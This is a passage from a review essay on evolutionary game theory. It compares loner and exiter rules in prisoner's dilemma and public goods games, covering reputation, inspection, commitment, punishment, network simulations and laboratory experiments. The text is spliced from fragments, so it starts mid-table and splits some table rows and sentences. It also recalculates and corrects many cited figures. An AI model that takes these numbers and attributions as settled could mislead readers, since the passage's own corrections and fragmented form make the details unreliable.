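| Type that dies out first when swings become too wide | Usually cooperators (at b = 1.8) | Exiters (at b = 1.4) |

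We can't confidently attribute these differences to the partner's payoff. The gap between 1.026 and 1.04 is about as large as the shift that Canova and Arenzon produced by changing only the timing of updates. The random graphs differ in size by a factor of up to 200, which makes chance fluctuations in the shares up to about 14 times as large in the smaller population. Those fluctuations could widen the swings and eliminate the exiters.

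There is still a good reason to expect some difference. In a well-mixed population, τ cancels when we compare cooperators with defectors. It doesn't cancel on a network, because neighbours can have different numbers of players who opt out around them. Suppose a defector has one cooperating neighbour and three neighbours who opt out. That cooperator has two other cooperators as neighbours, the defector, and one player who opts out. With b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3:

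| | With loners | With exiters |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Cooperator | 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 2 |
| Chance that he copies her if he picks her | 27% | 99% |

Here the loner rule helps the defector, who receives the partner's payoff three times, while the cooperator receives it only once. This payoff lets very small groups of cooperators displace loners, but it also supports defectors on the edge of a cooperative patch. Simulation is the only way to find out which effect is larger.

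The largest difference should appear at higher opt-out payoffs, which Szabó and Hauert did not test. In Hauert and Szabó's lattice game, all three types coexist when each player earns 0.82 from mutual cooperation and a loner earns 0.8, or 98% as much. Loners take over only when they earn more than the payoff from mutual cooperation, whereas exiters take over at 52% of it. The games also use different rules for imitation and for choosing partners, but this gap is much larger than any in the table.

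Cardinot, O'Riordan and Griffith (2017) report a contrary result in *The Impact of Coevolution and Abstention on the Emergence of Cooperation*. They placed about 10,000 players on a lattice with eight neighbours each and let players copy only neighbours who earned more. At σ = 0.6, loners took over for any b above 1.2. This can happen, even though a pair of cooperators would outearn the loners around it, if only isolated cooperators survive the early spread of defectors and loners. Each then earns exactly what her neighbours earn, so under this rule nobody copies her and she copies nobody. Under the Fermi rule, she would have an even chance of forming the pair she needs.

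We could settle the question on the lattice by running both matrices in one program and changing only τ, the abandoned partner's payoff, from 0 to 0.6 in small steps. Every run would use b = 1.4, σ = 0.6, the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, the same starting positions and several hundred thousand players. Exiters should take over at τ = 0. If loners also take over at τ = 0.6, the claim of irrelevance passes a hard test. If cooperators survive there, the intermediate runs will show how much an abandoned partner has to receive for this to happen.

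The random graph needs a separate comparison at b = 1.4 and σ = 0.3, with 5,000 and then a million players under each rule. If wide swings also wipe out one type in a small population with loners, population size explains the defectors' surprising win. A quicker check would be to set τ to zero in the pair-approximation equations and see whether the swings then begin below b = 1.4.

Scale-free networks may show the largest effect. If a cooperating hub's 50 neighbours are all loners, she earns 15, while a neighbour with four links earns only 1.2 and so will almost certainly copy her. If the neighbours are all exiters, she earns nothing and hardly anyone copies her.

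## Adding reputation, prior commitment or punishment

Cooperators on a network survive because they mostly meet one another, but in a well-mixed population they need some other protection from defectors. Repeating the game can provide it, and modellers have also let players know each other's reputations, promise beforehand to cooperate, or fine defectors. All of these can make cooperation stable once most players cooperate, but they help the first cooperators much less in a population where everyone opts out. Those cooperators' chances again depend on whether they face loners or exiters.

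### Knowing a partner's reputation

In the supplement to their paper on exit rights, Shen and colleagues suppose that each player knows a partner's reputation with probability p. A cooperator who recognises a defector gives him nothing, so a defector earns (1 − p)b on average from a cooperator instead of b. Exiters ignore reputations and leave everyone. The expected payoffs are those of the repeated game with 1 − p in place of q, so defectors earn (1 − p)bx + τz. Tit-for-tat exposes a defector after one round, while a known reputation exposes him before the game starts. Full cooperation is stable if (1 − p)b is below 1, which means that

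**p > (b − 1)/b**

With b = 1.5, cooperators must recognise more than one defector in three.

| Chance of knowing a reputation, p | What a defector earns from a cooperator | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | Unstable |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | Unstable |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Stable |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | Stable |

All-exit is also stable, even when everyone knows everyone's reputation. A lone cooperator among exiters earns 0 because the exiters leave despite her good reputation. When only cooperators and exiters remain, the dividing line is still x = σ, or 30% with the usual numbers. With loners, every population that starts with all three types ends in full cooperation if p is above one third, as in the repeated game.

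Shen and colleagues use σ = 0.01 and p = 0.75 as an example of a very small exit payoff, and write that cooperation then evolves no matter how few cooperators there are at the start. That is true only in the limit as σ goes to zero. At σ = 0.01, a population that starts with 0.5% cooperators and 99.5% exiters still ends in exit.

### Paying to inspect a partner

Exiters would do less harm if they used reputations to decide whom to leave. In a 2026 model by Shen and colleagues, players can pay a cost c to find out whether a partner is a defector. Inspectors leave defectors and play with everyone else. Cooperative inspectors then cooperate, while defecting inspectors look for cooperators to exploit. The other two strategies are to cooperate or defect without inspecting.

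The matrix below includes the values for b = 1.5, σ = 0.6 and c = 0.4, which come from one of the paper's examples.

| Own strategy | against a cooperator | against a defector | against a cooperative inspector | against a defecting inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | b = 1.5 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Cooperative inspector | 1 − c = 0.6 | σ − c = 0.2 | 1 − c = 0.6 | σ − c = 0.2 |
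| Defecting inspector | b − c = 1.1 | σ − c = 0.2 | **−c = −0.4** | σ − c = 0.2 |

In the three bold entries, the partner has left and the player who wanted to play gets nothing from the game. All are in the rows of players who defect. In the basic exiter game, cooperators also get this zero when their partner leaves, which is why they can't return once exiters are common. Here nobody leaves a cooperator, so exit harms only defectors, by depriving them of a victim.

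An inspector loses c in every meeting and gains σ in every meeting with a player who defects. If σ is below c, the gain never offsets the loss, and universal defection is the only stable state. If σ is above c, an inspector among defectors earns σ − c while the defectors earn 0, so inspectors spread.

As inspectors and cooperators replace defectors, there are fewer defectors to avoid and inspecting becomes less worthwhile. Let g be the combined share of cooperators and cooperative inspectors. Inspecting breaks even when σ(1 − g) = c, so

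**g = (σ − c)/σ**

This is one third for σ = 0.6 and c = 0.4.

Cooperating and defecting must also have equal payoffs. A cooperator earns g, while a defector earns b from each cooperator who doesn't inspect and nothing from anyone else. These payoffs are equal when a share (b − 1)/b of cooperators inspect, which is also the threshold for known reputations. In the example, 22% of the population cooperates without inspecting, 11% cooperates and inspects, and the other 67% defects with or without inspecting.

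Neither condition determines how the 67% divides between plain defectors and defecting inspectors, who earn the same here. Each possible division therefore gives a mixed equilibrium, and together these equilibria form a continuous line. Shen and colleagues find that they are stable only if plain defectors make up at least c/(bσ) of the population, or 44% in the example. At exactly 44%, the equilibrium is neutrally stable.

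The starting mix determines which point on the line a population can reach. Inspecting has the same net benefit for a cooperator as for a defector, so the replicator equation changes the odds of inspecting by the same factor in both groups. If cooperative players are more likely to inspect at the start, they always will be. Dulac's criterion, the test used earlier for groups with exiters, then gives the outcome when σ is above c:

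| Inspectors at the start | What happens |
|---|---|
| More common among cooperative players than among defecting ones | The population settles at a stable mixture |
| Equally common in both | The shares rise and fall forever without settling |
| Less common among cooperative players | The swings grow wider |

Shen and colleagues write that populations converge to the line of mixtures whenever the exit payoff exceeds the cost of inspection. Under the replicator equation, this happens only in the first case. If all four strategies start with equal shares, the combined share of cooperators and cooperative inspectors keeps swinging between about 19% and 59%. Their simulation of a well-mixed population settled, but its players used the Fermi rule and occasionally switched strategies at random.

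A higher exit payoff increases cooperation in this model. With c = 0.4, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases equilibrium g from 20% to 56%. Since g is also the average payoff, everyone gains.

However, the model has no player who simply exits from everyone. In the example, such a player would earn 0.6 without paying to inspect, while the mixture earns 0.33 on average, so unconditional exiters would spread. A mixture can resist them only if (σ − c)/σ is above σ, which requires

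c < σ(1 − σ)

The right side is never more than 1/4, so at c = 0.4 unconditional exiters could invade the mixture whatever the exit payoff. If c were only 0.1, the mixture at σ = 0.6 would earn 0.83 and exiters could not invade it. But universal exit would also be stable, because someone who inspects exiters loses c and gets at most σ.

The partner's payoff has the opposite effect here from its effect in the basic game. If a defector received σ when an inspector left him, as under the loner rule, he would lose less. In a mixture without defecting inspectors, 56% of cooperative players would then have to inspect to keep defectors in check, compared with 33% under the exiter rule.

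### Inspectors on networks

Shen and colleagues also placed 40,000 players on a lattice, on a small-world network with 1% of its links rewired, and on a nearly random network with 99% rewired. Each player had four neighbours. Unlike the earlier simulations of loners and exiters, these included mutation at a rate of one in a million, so a strategy that had died out could return.

On these networks, inspectors can survive even if exit pays less than inspection costs. For example, if two neighbouring cooperative inspectors are surrounded by defectors on a lattice, each inspector earns 1 − c from the other and σ − c from each of her three remaining neighbours, while the defectors around them earn nothing. With c = 0.4, she outearns those defectors if σ is above 0.2, half the cost of inspecting. In a well-mixed population, rare inspectors hardly ever meet one another, so they can't offset their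 losses from inspecting defectors.

The lattice simulations with b = 1.5 and c = 0.4 gave these outcomes:

| Exit payoff σ | Who survives | How they replace one another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Only defectors | Inspectors shield cooperators for a while, then both disappear |
| 0.4 | Cooperators, defectors and cooperative inspectors | Defectors replace cooperators, cooperative inspectors replace defectors, and cooperators replace cooperative inspectors |
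| 0.5 | All four | As at 0.4, except that defecting inspectors replace the defectors before cooperative inspectors replace them |
| 0.9 | Everyone except plain defectors | Defecting inspectors replace cooperators, cooperative inspectors replace defecting ones, and cooperators return |

Cooperators replace cooperative inspectors because they avoid the cost of inspecting. Once the inspectors are gone, defectors can return.

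At b = 1.02, cooperators and defectors can coexist on a network without any inspectors. With an exit payoff of 0.9, all three networks had lasting swings across the whole population. At b = 1.5, a high exit payoff produced such swings only on the nearly random network, where they replaced much of the region without defectors. Long-range links had the same effect in the earlier loner model.

### Promising to cooperate first

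Inspection requires information about the partner. Players could instead make a promise before the game. Song and Han study this under the loner rule. Each player first accepts or refuses a commitment, which takes effect only if both accept, and each then pays a cost. Each player then cooperates, defects or exits, and this choice may depend on whether the commitment is in effect. There are 18 strategies (2 × 3 × 3), since a strategy specifies whether to accept, which move to make with a commitment and which to make without one.

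The model uses T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, with 100 players, rare mutations and s = 0.1. On its own, the commitment is not binding and doesn't change which move has the highest payoff. Players readily promise and then leave. They are more willing to promise than in a compulsory game because they can still leave safely.

Song and Han therefore add a reward, u, for players who keep their commitment. They compare two versions:

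- The strict rule pays u only to committed players who cooperate.
- The flexible rule pays u to committed players who cooperate or exit.

With an exit payoff of 0.1, the strict rule moves the population from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when u reaches about 0.75. A rational player would cooperate only if u were above 1, because defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. The evolving population can switch at a lower u because players who commit and then defect are easy to displace. Making the commitment lowers their payoff and they earn nothing from one another, so players who refuse to commit do better. Players who cooperate only under a commitment can then replace those who refuse. At u = 0.75, defecting against them gains only 0.25, so defectors are slow to come back.

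The flexible rule also produces cooperation at a moderate reward, but it lets players gain by promising, exiting and collecting the reward. When the reward is low and the commitment cost moderate, exit becomes the most common behaviour. Under the strict rule, a higher exit payoff mainly reduces the number of players who promise and then defect, whereas under the flexible rule it draws players away from cooperation.

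More cooperation doesn't always raise total payoffs. When the commitment cost was 0.1 and the reward was at most 0.5, the flexible rule gave the higher total over a much wider range of exit payoffs than it did with larger rewards. It did best when the exit payoff was high, since the strict rule then discourages people from taking a good alternative. Doubling the commitment cost to 0.2 shifted the advantage back towards the strict rule. The totals leave out the rewards, because the institution's expense cancels the players' gain.

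The choice of loner payoffs is questionable for broken promises. Someone who has a promise from a partner is more likely to turn down other offers, so a later withdrawal may leave her with nothing, as in the exiter rule. Under that rule, total payoffs in a population where everyone exits would be the same, because both players in each pair would still earn σ. But the first cooperators to enter it would earn less than the people around them instead of the same, so the population would stay in that state longer. The strict rule would then have another advantage, because it doesn't reward people for deserting a partner.

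### Punishing defectors among loners

The reward in that model comes from an institution. Players can also enforce cooperation themselves by paying to fine defectors, which researchers call altruistic punishment. But cooperators who leave the punishing to others avoid its cost, and if they replace the punishers, defectors can return.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, examined whether loners help punishers become established. They invited five people at a time from a population of 100 to a public goods game. Each contribution cost 1, the pool tripled, and non-participants earned 1. A punisher also contributed, then paid 0.3 for each defector in the group to fine that defector 1. A defector among four punishers saved 0.4 by not contributing and lost 4 in fines. With rare mutations and a selection strength of 0.249, the population spent its time as follows:

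| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators who don't punish | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, with punishers | **72%** | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Voluntary, without punishers | None in the model | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 0% | 100% | None in the model |
| Voluntary, with fines for non-participants too | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

Punishers do well only if people can choose not to participate. A lone punisher among defectors lowers her own payoff by fining all of them and soon disappears. Among non-participants she has nobody to punish and loses nothing, so she can persist until a second contributor appears by chance. If non-participants are fined too, she loses this safety, and the punishers' share falls to 40%. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes little difference, because punishers, defectors and those cooperators are rarely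 present together.

Traulsen and Hauert add punishers to their game with loners and very strong selection. Cooperators, defectors and loners displace one another as before, and each of the three possible mutants is equally likely. Punishers add these possibilities:

- Among cooperators who don't punish, a punisher earns the same as everyone else and takes over with probability 1/N, where N is the population size.
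- Among defectors, a punisher always fails.
- Among loners, a punisher takes over with probability 1/2, as a cooperator does.
- When everyone punishes, defectors and loners fail. A cooperator who doesn't punish takes over with probability 1/N.

To find the long-run shares, we balance how often the population enters and leaves each state. The cooperator, defector and loner states take up equal amounts of time. For each unit of time in any one of them, the population spends 1 + N/2 units as punishers. Punishers therefore hold

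**(2 + N)/(8 + N)**

of the time. For N = 92 this is 94%, with 2% for each of the other states. Their share grows with the population because only neutral drift ends their rule, and a single mutant takes over a large population by drift less often.

### Punishing defectors among exiters

If exiters replace loners, a population under very strong selection still never leaves all-exit, so the long-run share of punishers is zero. Fines can't change this because an all-exit population has nobody to fine.

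In 2023, Shen and colleagues studied exiters under weaker selection, with N = 100 and s = 0.2. Players meet in pairs with b = 1.5, and a punisher pays 0.1 to fine a defector 0.3. As the exit payoff rose from zero, the punishers' share increased to a peak below 20%, then fell until they died out. Cooperators who didn't punish also survived. Shen and colleagues conclude that loners support punishment better than exiters do.

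The gap between 94% and less than 20% exaggerates the effect of exiters because the two studies use different games and very different selection strengths. The 72% that Hauert and colleagues found at s = 0.249 is a closer comparison, but it comes from groups of five with much heavier fines. In the exiter study, a defector who meets a punisher earns 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, while a punisher who meets another punisher earns 1. The fine is too small to deter defection, so defectors can invade punishers directly.

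We can separate these effects by putting both rules into the same two-player game and using the fixation formula for small populations. The table shows the share of time the population consists of punishers for N = 100, b = 1.5, σ = 0.3 and a punishment cost of 0.1.

| Fine | A defector's payoff from a punisher | Loners, s = 0.2 | Exiters, s = 0.2 | Loners, very large s | Exiters, very large s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
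| 0.3 | 1.2 | 21% | 12% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 58% | 42% | 94% | 0% |

At s = 0.2, the size of the fine matters more than the rule for opting out. Raising the fine from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the punishers' share by at least 30 percentage points under either rule, while replacing exiters with loners increases it by 9 or 16, depending on the fine. With a fine of 0.3, punishers stay near 20% even with loners. Under very strong selection, exiters eliminate punishers whatever the fine, and loners help punishers greatly only if the fine deters defectors.

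In an infinite population, punishment with exiters can lead to either of two stable outcomes, universal exit or a mixture of punishers and cooperators who don't punish. In the mixture, punishers make up more than (b − 1)/β of the population, where β is the fine. With β = 0.8 and b = 1.5, that threshold is 62.5%. The mixture can exist only if b < 1 + β. Shen and colleagues reverse this inequality in a summary sentence in their main text, writing b − β > 1, but state it correctly in the theorem in their supplement.

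### Punishers on a lattice

Because cooperators on a lattice can return from exit in small groups, punishers have better prospects there. Shen and colleagues ran simulations with the same cost of 0.1 and fine of 0.3, on lattices of 40,000 to 640,000 players. Exiters took over when σ was above about 0.51, almost the same limit as without punishment. Below it, the outcome depended on the temptation b:

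| Temptation b | Who survives when σ is between 0 and 0.51 |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.19 | Punishers and cooperators who don't punish, with no defectors |
| About 1.19 to 1.29 | Punishers and defectors |
| Above about 1.29 | Defectors, exiters, and either punishers or cooperators who don't punish |

Without punishment, cooperators on a lattice need exiters to survive once b passes about 1.04. Fines raise that threshold to about 1.29. The exiters' upper limit hardly changes because punishers cannot fine players who leave.

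When b is above 1.29, the two kinds of cooperator never survive together. Both survive by taking territory from exiters, who take it from defectors. Punishers resist defectors better, but punishing lowers their payoff, so the winner changes as the exit payoff σ rises. At b = 1.8, punishers survive when σ is between about 0.06 and 0.16, cooperators who don't punish survive between 0.17 and 0.25, and punishers survive again from 0.25 to 0.51. Either kind may win when σ is close to zero or around 0.16 to 0.17.

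In those uncertain ranges, the outcome depends on the starting mix. At σ = 0.05, Shen and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each of several starts. When 97% of players began as exiters, punishers survived in 36% of runs and cooperators who don't punish in 62%. When 97% began as cooperators who don't punish, they survived in 95% of runs. At σ = 0.4, 23% of the runs that began with mostly defectors ended in universal exit. The researchers suspect the lattice was too small and a larger one would have kept all three types.

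### When defectors and loners can punish too

In all of these models, only cooperators can punish. In experiments, some people also pay to punish cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, let every type punish every other type. Punishment then no longer meaningfully increased cooperation, and the population went back to cycling among cooperators, defectors and loners. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* reproduced this result and found less cooperation and more opting out than in the game without punishment.

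The payoffs suggest one reason. Cooperators can enter a loner population because the first cooperator earns as much as the loners. If a loner fines her 0.3, her payoff falls from σ = 0.3 to 0, which is what she would get with an exiter. Loners who punish participants therefore create the same barrier as exiters. Punishing lowers their own payoff only when a participant appears, so until then they earn as much as other loners and can become common by drift.

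García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, replied that the objection depends on loners being open to punishment. If loners can't be punished, cooperators who punish defectors prevail even though others can punish cooperators. Whether loners should be exempt depends on the situation. A farmer who keeps to his own land may be impossible to punish, but villagers can shun a neighbour who refuses to join a shared project.

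Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, give a different reply for networks without an exit option. They point out that punishing cooperators also lowers the punisher's payoff. Defectors who leave it to other defectors avoid that loss, just as some cooperators leave the punishing of defectors to others. This can make punishing defectors effective again, but the model doesn't show what would happen if players could opt out.

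Reputation can also limit antisocial punishment without exempting loners from punishment. In *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, players meet repeatedly in the same groups and can base their actions on the average reputation of the other members. Without punishment, a norm that ranks loners above defectors but below cooperators raised cooperation from about 20% of actions to about 40%. Most of the increase came from players who would otherwise have opted out. When every kind of punishment was also allowed, cooperation was high under every norm that didn't rank loners below defectors. Under those norms, players punished defectors much less often and almost never punished cooperators.

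## What people do when they may opt out

Experiments test whether people behave as the models assume, but nearly all experiments on opting out use the loner rule. Researchers also judge success differently, so the same results can look good or bad.

### Three measures of success

- **Cooperation among those who play** is f in the models. Some papers call it relative or conditional cooperation.
- **Cooperation among everyone** is x, which counts people who opt out as not cooperating. Some papers call it absolute or unconditional cooperation.
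- **Total earnings** include the fallback payoffs of people who opt out.

Suppose a researcher pairs 100 people at random to play the weak game with b = 1.5. When everyone has to play, half of them cooperate. Of these people, 30 of the defectors and 10 of the cooperators opt out when they may do so for σ = 0.3.

| | Everyone must play | May opt out, loner rule | May opt out, exiter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
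| Cooperators, defectors, opted out | 50, 50, 0 | 40, 20, 40 | 40, 20, 40 |
| Cooperation among those who play | 50% | **67%** | **67%** |
| Cooperation among everyone | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Average earnings | 0.625 | 0.472 | 0.400 |

A researcher who reported only the first measure would conclude that the option had worked. Earnings can fall even if no cooperator leaves. If all 40 who opted out had been defectors, cooperation among everyone would have stayed at 50%, but average earnings under the loner rule would still have dropped to 0.517. A cooperator and a defector earn 1.5 between them in this game, but only 0.6 if the defector becomes a loner.

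*Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern when the same participants played similar games with and without an exit option. As Shen and colleagues summarise the results, exit mostly replaced defection, so relative cooperation rose while absolute cooperation fell. The two players' joint earnings were generally lower with the option. The size of the effect depended on the stakes, on whether the two players had the same payoffs, and on how far their interests conflicted. Whether the study is evidence about loners or exiters depends on what a deserted partner received. In the example above, that alone changes the loss in average earnings from 0.15 to 0.23.

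*Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hauk and Nagel, 2000) reports both of the first two measures for students in Barcelona, with 21 in each of three versions of a ten-round game. Two cooperators earned 5 points each per round, and two defectors lost 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 6. In two versions, players decided before each round whether to play. Both got zero if no game took place, so the version in which both had to agree to play is a loner game with σ = τ = 0.

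| Version | Cooperated | Defected | No game | Cooperation in games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 36% | 64% | None | 36% |
| One willing player is enough | 38% | 26% | 36% | 58% |
| Both must be willing | 25% | 20% | 54% | 51% |

The 51% in the last row doesn't quite fit the other figures, which imply about 56%, but both are well above 36%. Requiring both players to agree therefore raised the cooperation rate among those who played but lowered it among all participants.

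We can't work out average earnings from these percentages, because earnings also depend on who met whom. When everyone had to play, the average could be anywhere from about 0.1 points per round, if cooperators met only defectors, to about 1.2, if cooperators met only each other. When both players had to agree to play, it could be between about 0.5 and 1.1.

### Who chooses to play

Under the loner rule, playing beats opting out only if partners cooperate often enough, and that threshold is higher for cooperators than for defectors. So if everyone has the same expectations of their partners, cooperators have more reason to leave. In *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) derived a similar prediction for self-interested players, that an exit option would make cooperators more likely than defectors to leave a group.

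But people's expectations may differ. Cooperators often assume that others resemble them, a false consensus bias that could make them more willing to play. In *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) tested the effect of free entry in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A game took place only if both players wanted it, and otherwise both got the fallback payoff, so the experiment tested the loner option. Total earnings were higher when people could choose whether to play, and those who intended to cooperate did better relative to those who intended to defect. Orbell and Dawes attribute both results to the cooperators' greater willingness to play. They found no sign that cooperators could recognise defectors and avoid them.

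Researchers cannot easily tell what someone who opted out would have done. In the 1984 experiment, people chose to cooperate or defect before deciding whether to take part, so the first choice did not affect the earnings of those who then left. Orbell and Dawes instead estimated the intentions of non-players from a separate group who had to play. Hauk and Nagel object that someone might cooperate in a compulsory game and defect in a voluntary one.

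Their version in which one willing player was enough for the game to go ahead gives more direct evidence. Players who tried to opt out but had to play anyway defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for players who had chosen to play. This suggests that players who intend to defect are more eager to opt out. But the same partners met for ten rounds, so some players may have tried to leave a partner who had already defected, and then retaliated when they couldn't.

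Nosenzo and Tufano (2017), in *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*, found no benefit from free entry. Their working paper, *Entry or Exit?* (2015), describes the experiment in detail. Pairs of students at the University of Nottingham played once, with 20 tokens each. Players earned 3 points for each token they kept, and each token contributed earned both players 2 points. Two full contributors earned 80 points each, and two players who gave nothing earned 60 each. If one player contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor earned 40 and the other player earned 100.

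In the entry versions, students decided whether to take part before they chose a contribution. If either student in a pair refused, both received the fallback, as under the loner rule. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported figures, with pairs that didn't play counted as contributing nothing.

| Version | Students | Contributed by those who played | Contributed by everyone | Average earnings |
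|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must play | 68 | 22% | 22% | 64.4 |
| May refuse, fallback of 61 | 92 | 22% | 16% | 63.5 |
| May refuse, fallback of 70 | 154 | 22% | 5% | **68.6** |

(In the last row, 38 students contributed, which means that 58 of the 77 pairs included a refusal. The working paper's text gives 54.)

When the fallback was 61 points, 86% of students took part. Someone who planned to contribute nothing needed to expect only half a token from their partner to do better by playing, so the fallback did little to keep free riders out. When the fallback was 70 points, such a player had to expect five tokens, slightly more than the average contribution of 4.4. Only half of the students took part, and those who did were still no more generous. Earnings rose even though there was much less cooperation, because 70 points was more than most pairs could make by playing.

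Nosenzo and Tufano checked for false consensus by having everyone first play a prisoner's dilemma and guess how many others would cooperate in it. Cooperators expected more cooperation than free riders did, but neither cooperativeness nor optimism seemed to affect who entered the later game. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why Orbell and Dawes found otherwise.

### Refusing after seeing what the partner did

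Another 68 students in Nottingham contributed first, saw the partner's contribution, and then confirmed or withdrew. If either withdrew, both received 61. Nosenzo and Tufano call this version "exit", but the payoffs follow the loner rule. Average contributions more than doubled, to 47% of the tokens. The share of students who gave nothing fell from 43% to 25%, and the share who gave everything rose from 6% to 24%. These figures include contributions that a player later cancelled by withdrawing, so they overstate what the pairs produced.

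The timing of the refusal made the difference because a student who refused before the game had to refuse everyone, while one who refused afterwards could single out free riders, like the players in Shen and colleagues' model who pay to inspect a partner.

Self-interest explains only part of the increase. Suppose Ann contributes ten tokens and Bob contributes none. She would earn 50 points and he would earn 80, so if she withdraws, she gains 11 points and he loses 19. But if Bob contributes six tokens, she would earn 62 and he would earn 74. A self-interested Ann would then confirm, because she earns one point more than the fallback. Bob can therefore give less than Ann without making her withdraw, and if both reason this way, contributions fall until neither gives more than two tokens.

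The students gave over nine on average. Nosenzo and Tufano report that those who withdrew did so mainly to retaliate against free riders, and that the others seem to have expected this. People who resent being exploited may withdraw even when they lose a few points by doing so, so the threat of withdrawal also works against smaller shortfalls.

The option to withdraw also made contributing safe, because nobody could end up with less than 61. Nosenzo and Tufano think the threat to free riders mattered more, but safety may also have helped. Under the exiter rule, the threat would be stronger but the safety would disappear, since a generous player could lose her fallback if her partner withdrew first. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether contributions would have risen further or fallen under that rule.

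### Cycles in a voluntary public goods game

In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested whether cooperators, defectors and loners replace one another in larger groups. They recruited 280 students in Germany and divided them into 20 populations of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six students from a population, and each could take €1.25 as a loner or join a common project. Those who joined chose whether to contribute €1.25, and the computer multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among everyone who had joined. If only one student joined, that student also received the loner's €1.25.

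For the first seven rounds, the researchers displayed false results in which one behaviour was common. In round eight the students reacted as the theory predicts:

| Behaviour the display made look common | Most frequent real choice in round eight |
|---|---|
| Defecting | Opting out |
| Opting out | Cooperating |
| Cooperating | Defecting |

Over the next 50 rounds, when students saw the true results, the most common behaviour changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction. This supports the predicted cycle, but it doesn't show whether students copied high earners, as they do in the model, or worked out the best response themselves.

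Players opted out about 33% of the time, less than the predicted 42%. Among those who joined, 43% contributed, slightly more than the predicted 38%, given by σ/(r − 1). Contributors averaged €1.32 a round and defectors €1.46, compared with the loner's €1.25. Cooperation persisted for 50 rounds but raised earnings only a little above the loner's, whereas universal contribution would have paid €3.25 each. The experiment had no compulsory version, so it doesn't measure how much of the cooperation was due to the option to stay out.

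Exiter payoffs would have made very little difference in most of these rounds. When a third of people opt out, the chance that all five others in a student's group do so is about 0.4%, so paying her nothing when she is left alone would cost her half a cent on average. During the false displays of opting out, loners made up 79% of the choices shown. At that share, a student who wants to play has about a 31% chance of being left alone, and paying her nothing in that case would cost her €0.38 on average. A test of exiters in this design should therefore concentrate on what students do after such a display.

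Boun My and Chalvignac, in *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, also found that a high fallback payoff could counteract the usual decline in contributions when a public goods game is repeated. Nosenzo and Tufano describe the effect as weak but positive. In their own one-shot game, a higher fallback payoff had no such effect, perhaps because nobody could leave a bad group and come back later.

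### Changing only the deserted partner's payoff

A literature search found no experiment that changes only what a deserted partner receives. The closest is Wilson and Wu's *At-Will Relationships* (2016), in which students in Pittsburgh played a repeated game. On average, two cooperators earned $1.47 each per round and two defectors $1.15 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned $1.75 and the cooperator $0.75. Either player could end the partnership for good. In three versions, if only one player left, she received $1.25 for that round and each later one, while her partner's payoff differed between versions. The results are for the last ten matches, when students had experience of the game.

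| Deserted partner's payoff per round | Students | Cooperated in first round | Partnerships still active, rounds 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 | 27 | **9%** | 1% |
| $1.25 (loner rule) | 42 | 57% | 70% |
| $1.35 | 29 | 48% | 76% |

When the deserted partner received only $0.75, students chose to leave in 89% of first-round decisions. Students who might otherwise have cooperated had to worry about being left behind, and the only sure way to avoid that was to leave at once. When the deserted partner received slightly more than the leaver, students seldom left a failing partnership and more often defected.

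If both players left, a coin toss decided who got the higher payoff. In the $0.75 version, each player therefore received $1.00 on average, less than for mutual defection. Both would have received $1.25 under the exiter rule, so the coin toss should have discouraged leaving, yet nearly everyone left. But desertion was also harsher than in the weak exiter game, because a deserted player received $0.75, which is less than mutual defection pays. In the weak exiter game, those two payoffs are equal.

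In a fourth version, with 27 students, the player who had cooperated more received $1.25 when a partnership ended and the other received $0.75. First-round cooperation rose to 89%. Players had almost never cooperated when the deserter received the $1.25 and the deserted player the $0.75.

A cleaner test would use a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that pays each player $10 for mutual cooperation, $15 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing for cooperating with a defector or for mutual defection. Anyone who opts out would get $3, even if both players do. If only one player opts out, the other would get $3, $1.50 or nothing, depending on which group they were in. Another group would not be allowed to opt out.

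The rule matters most when many people opt out, so the researcher should ask participants what they would do if 10%, 40% or 70% of earlier participants had opted out, and then pay them for a match with someone from such a group. If a participant expects 70% to opt out and the rest to split evenly between cooperating and defecting, cooperating would earn her an average of $3.60 under the loner rule but only $1.50 under the exiter rule, compared with $3 for opting out. If she expects only 10% to opt out, her average earnings from cooperating differ by $0.30 between the rules, and an experiment could easily miss the effect.

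People may also be reluctant to opt out if it costs a stranger $3, a motive the models don't include. To measure this, the researcher could add games in which only one player may opt out. Her partner can't opt out on her, and he has no new reason to cooperate or defect, because her refusal costs him the same whichever he chooses. If she opts out less often when he would get nothing than when he would still get something, she probably cares about his loss, and if she opts out more often, she may want to cause it.

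### The right to leave a collective farm

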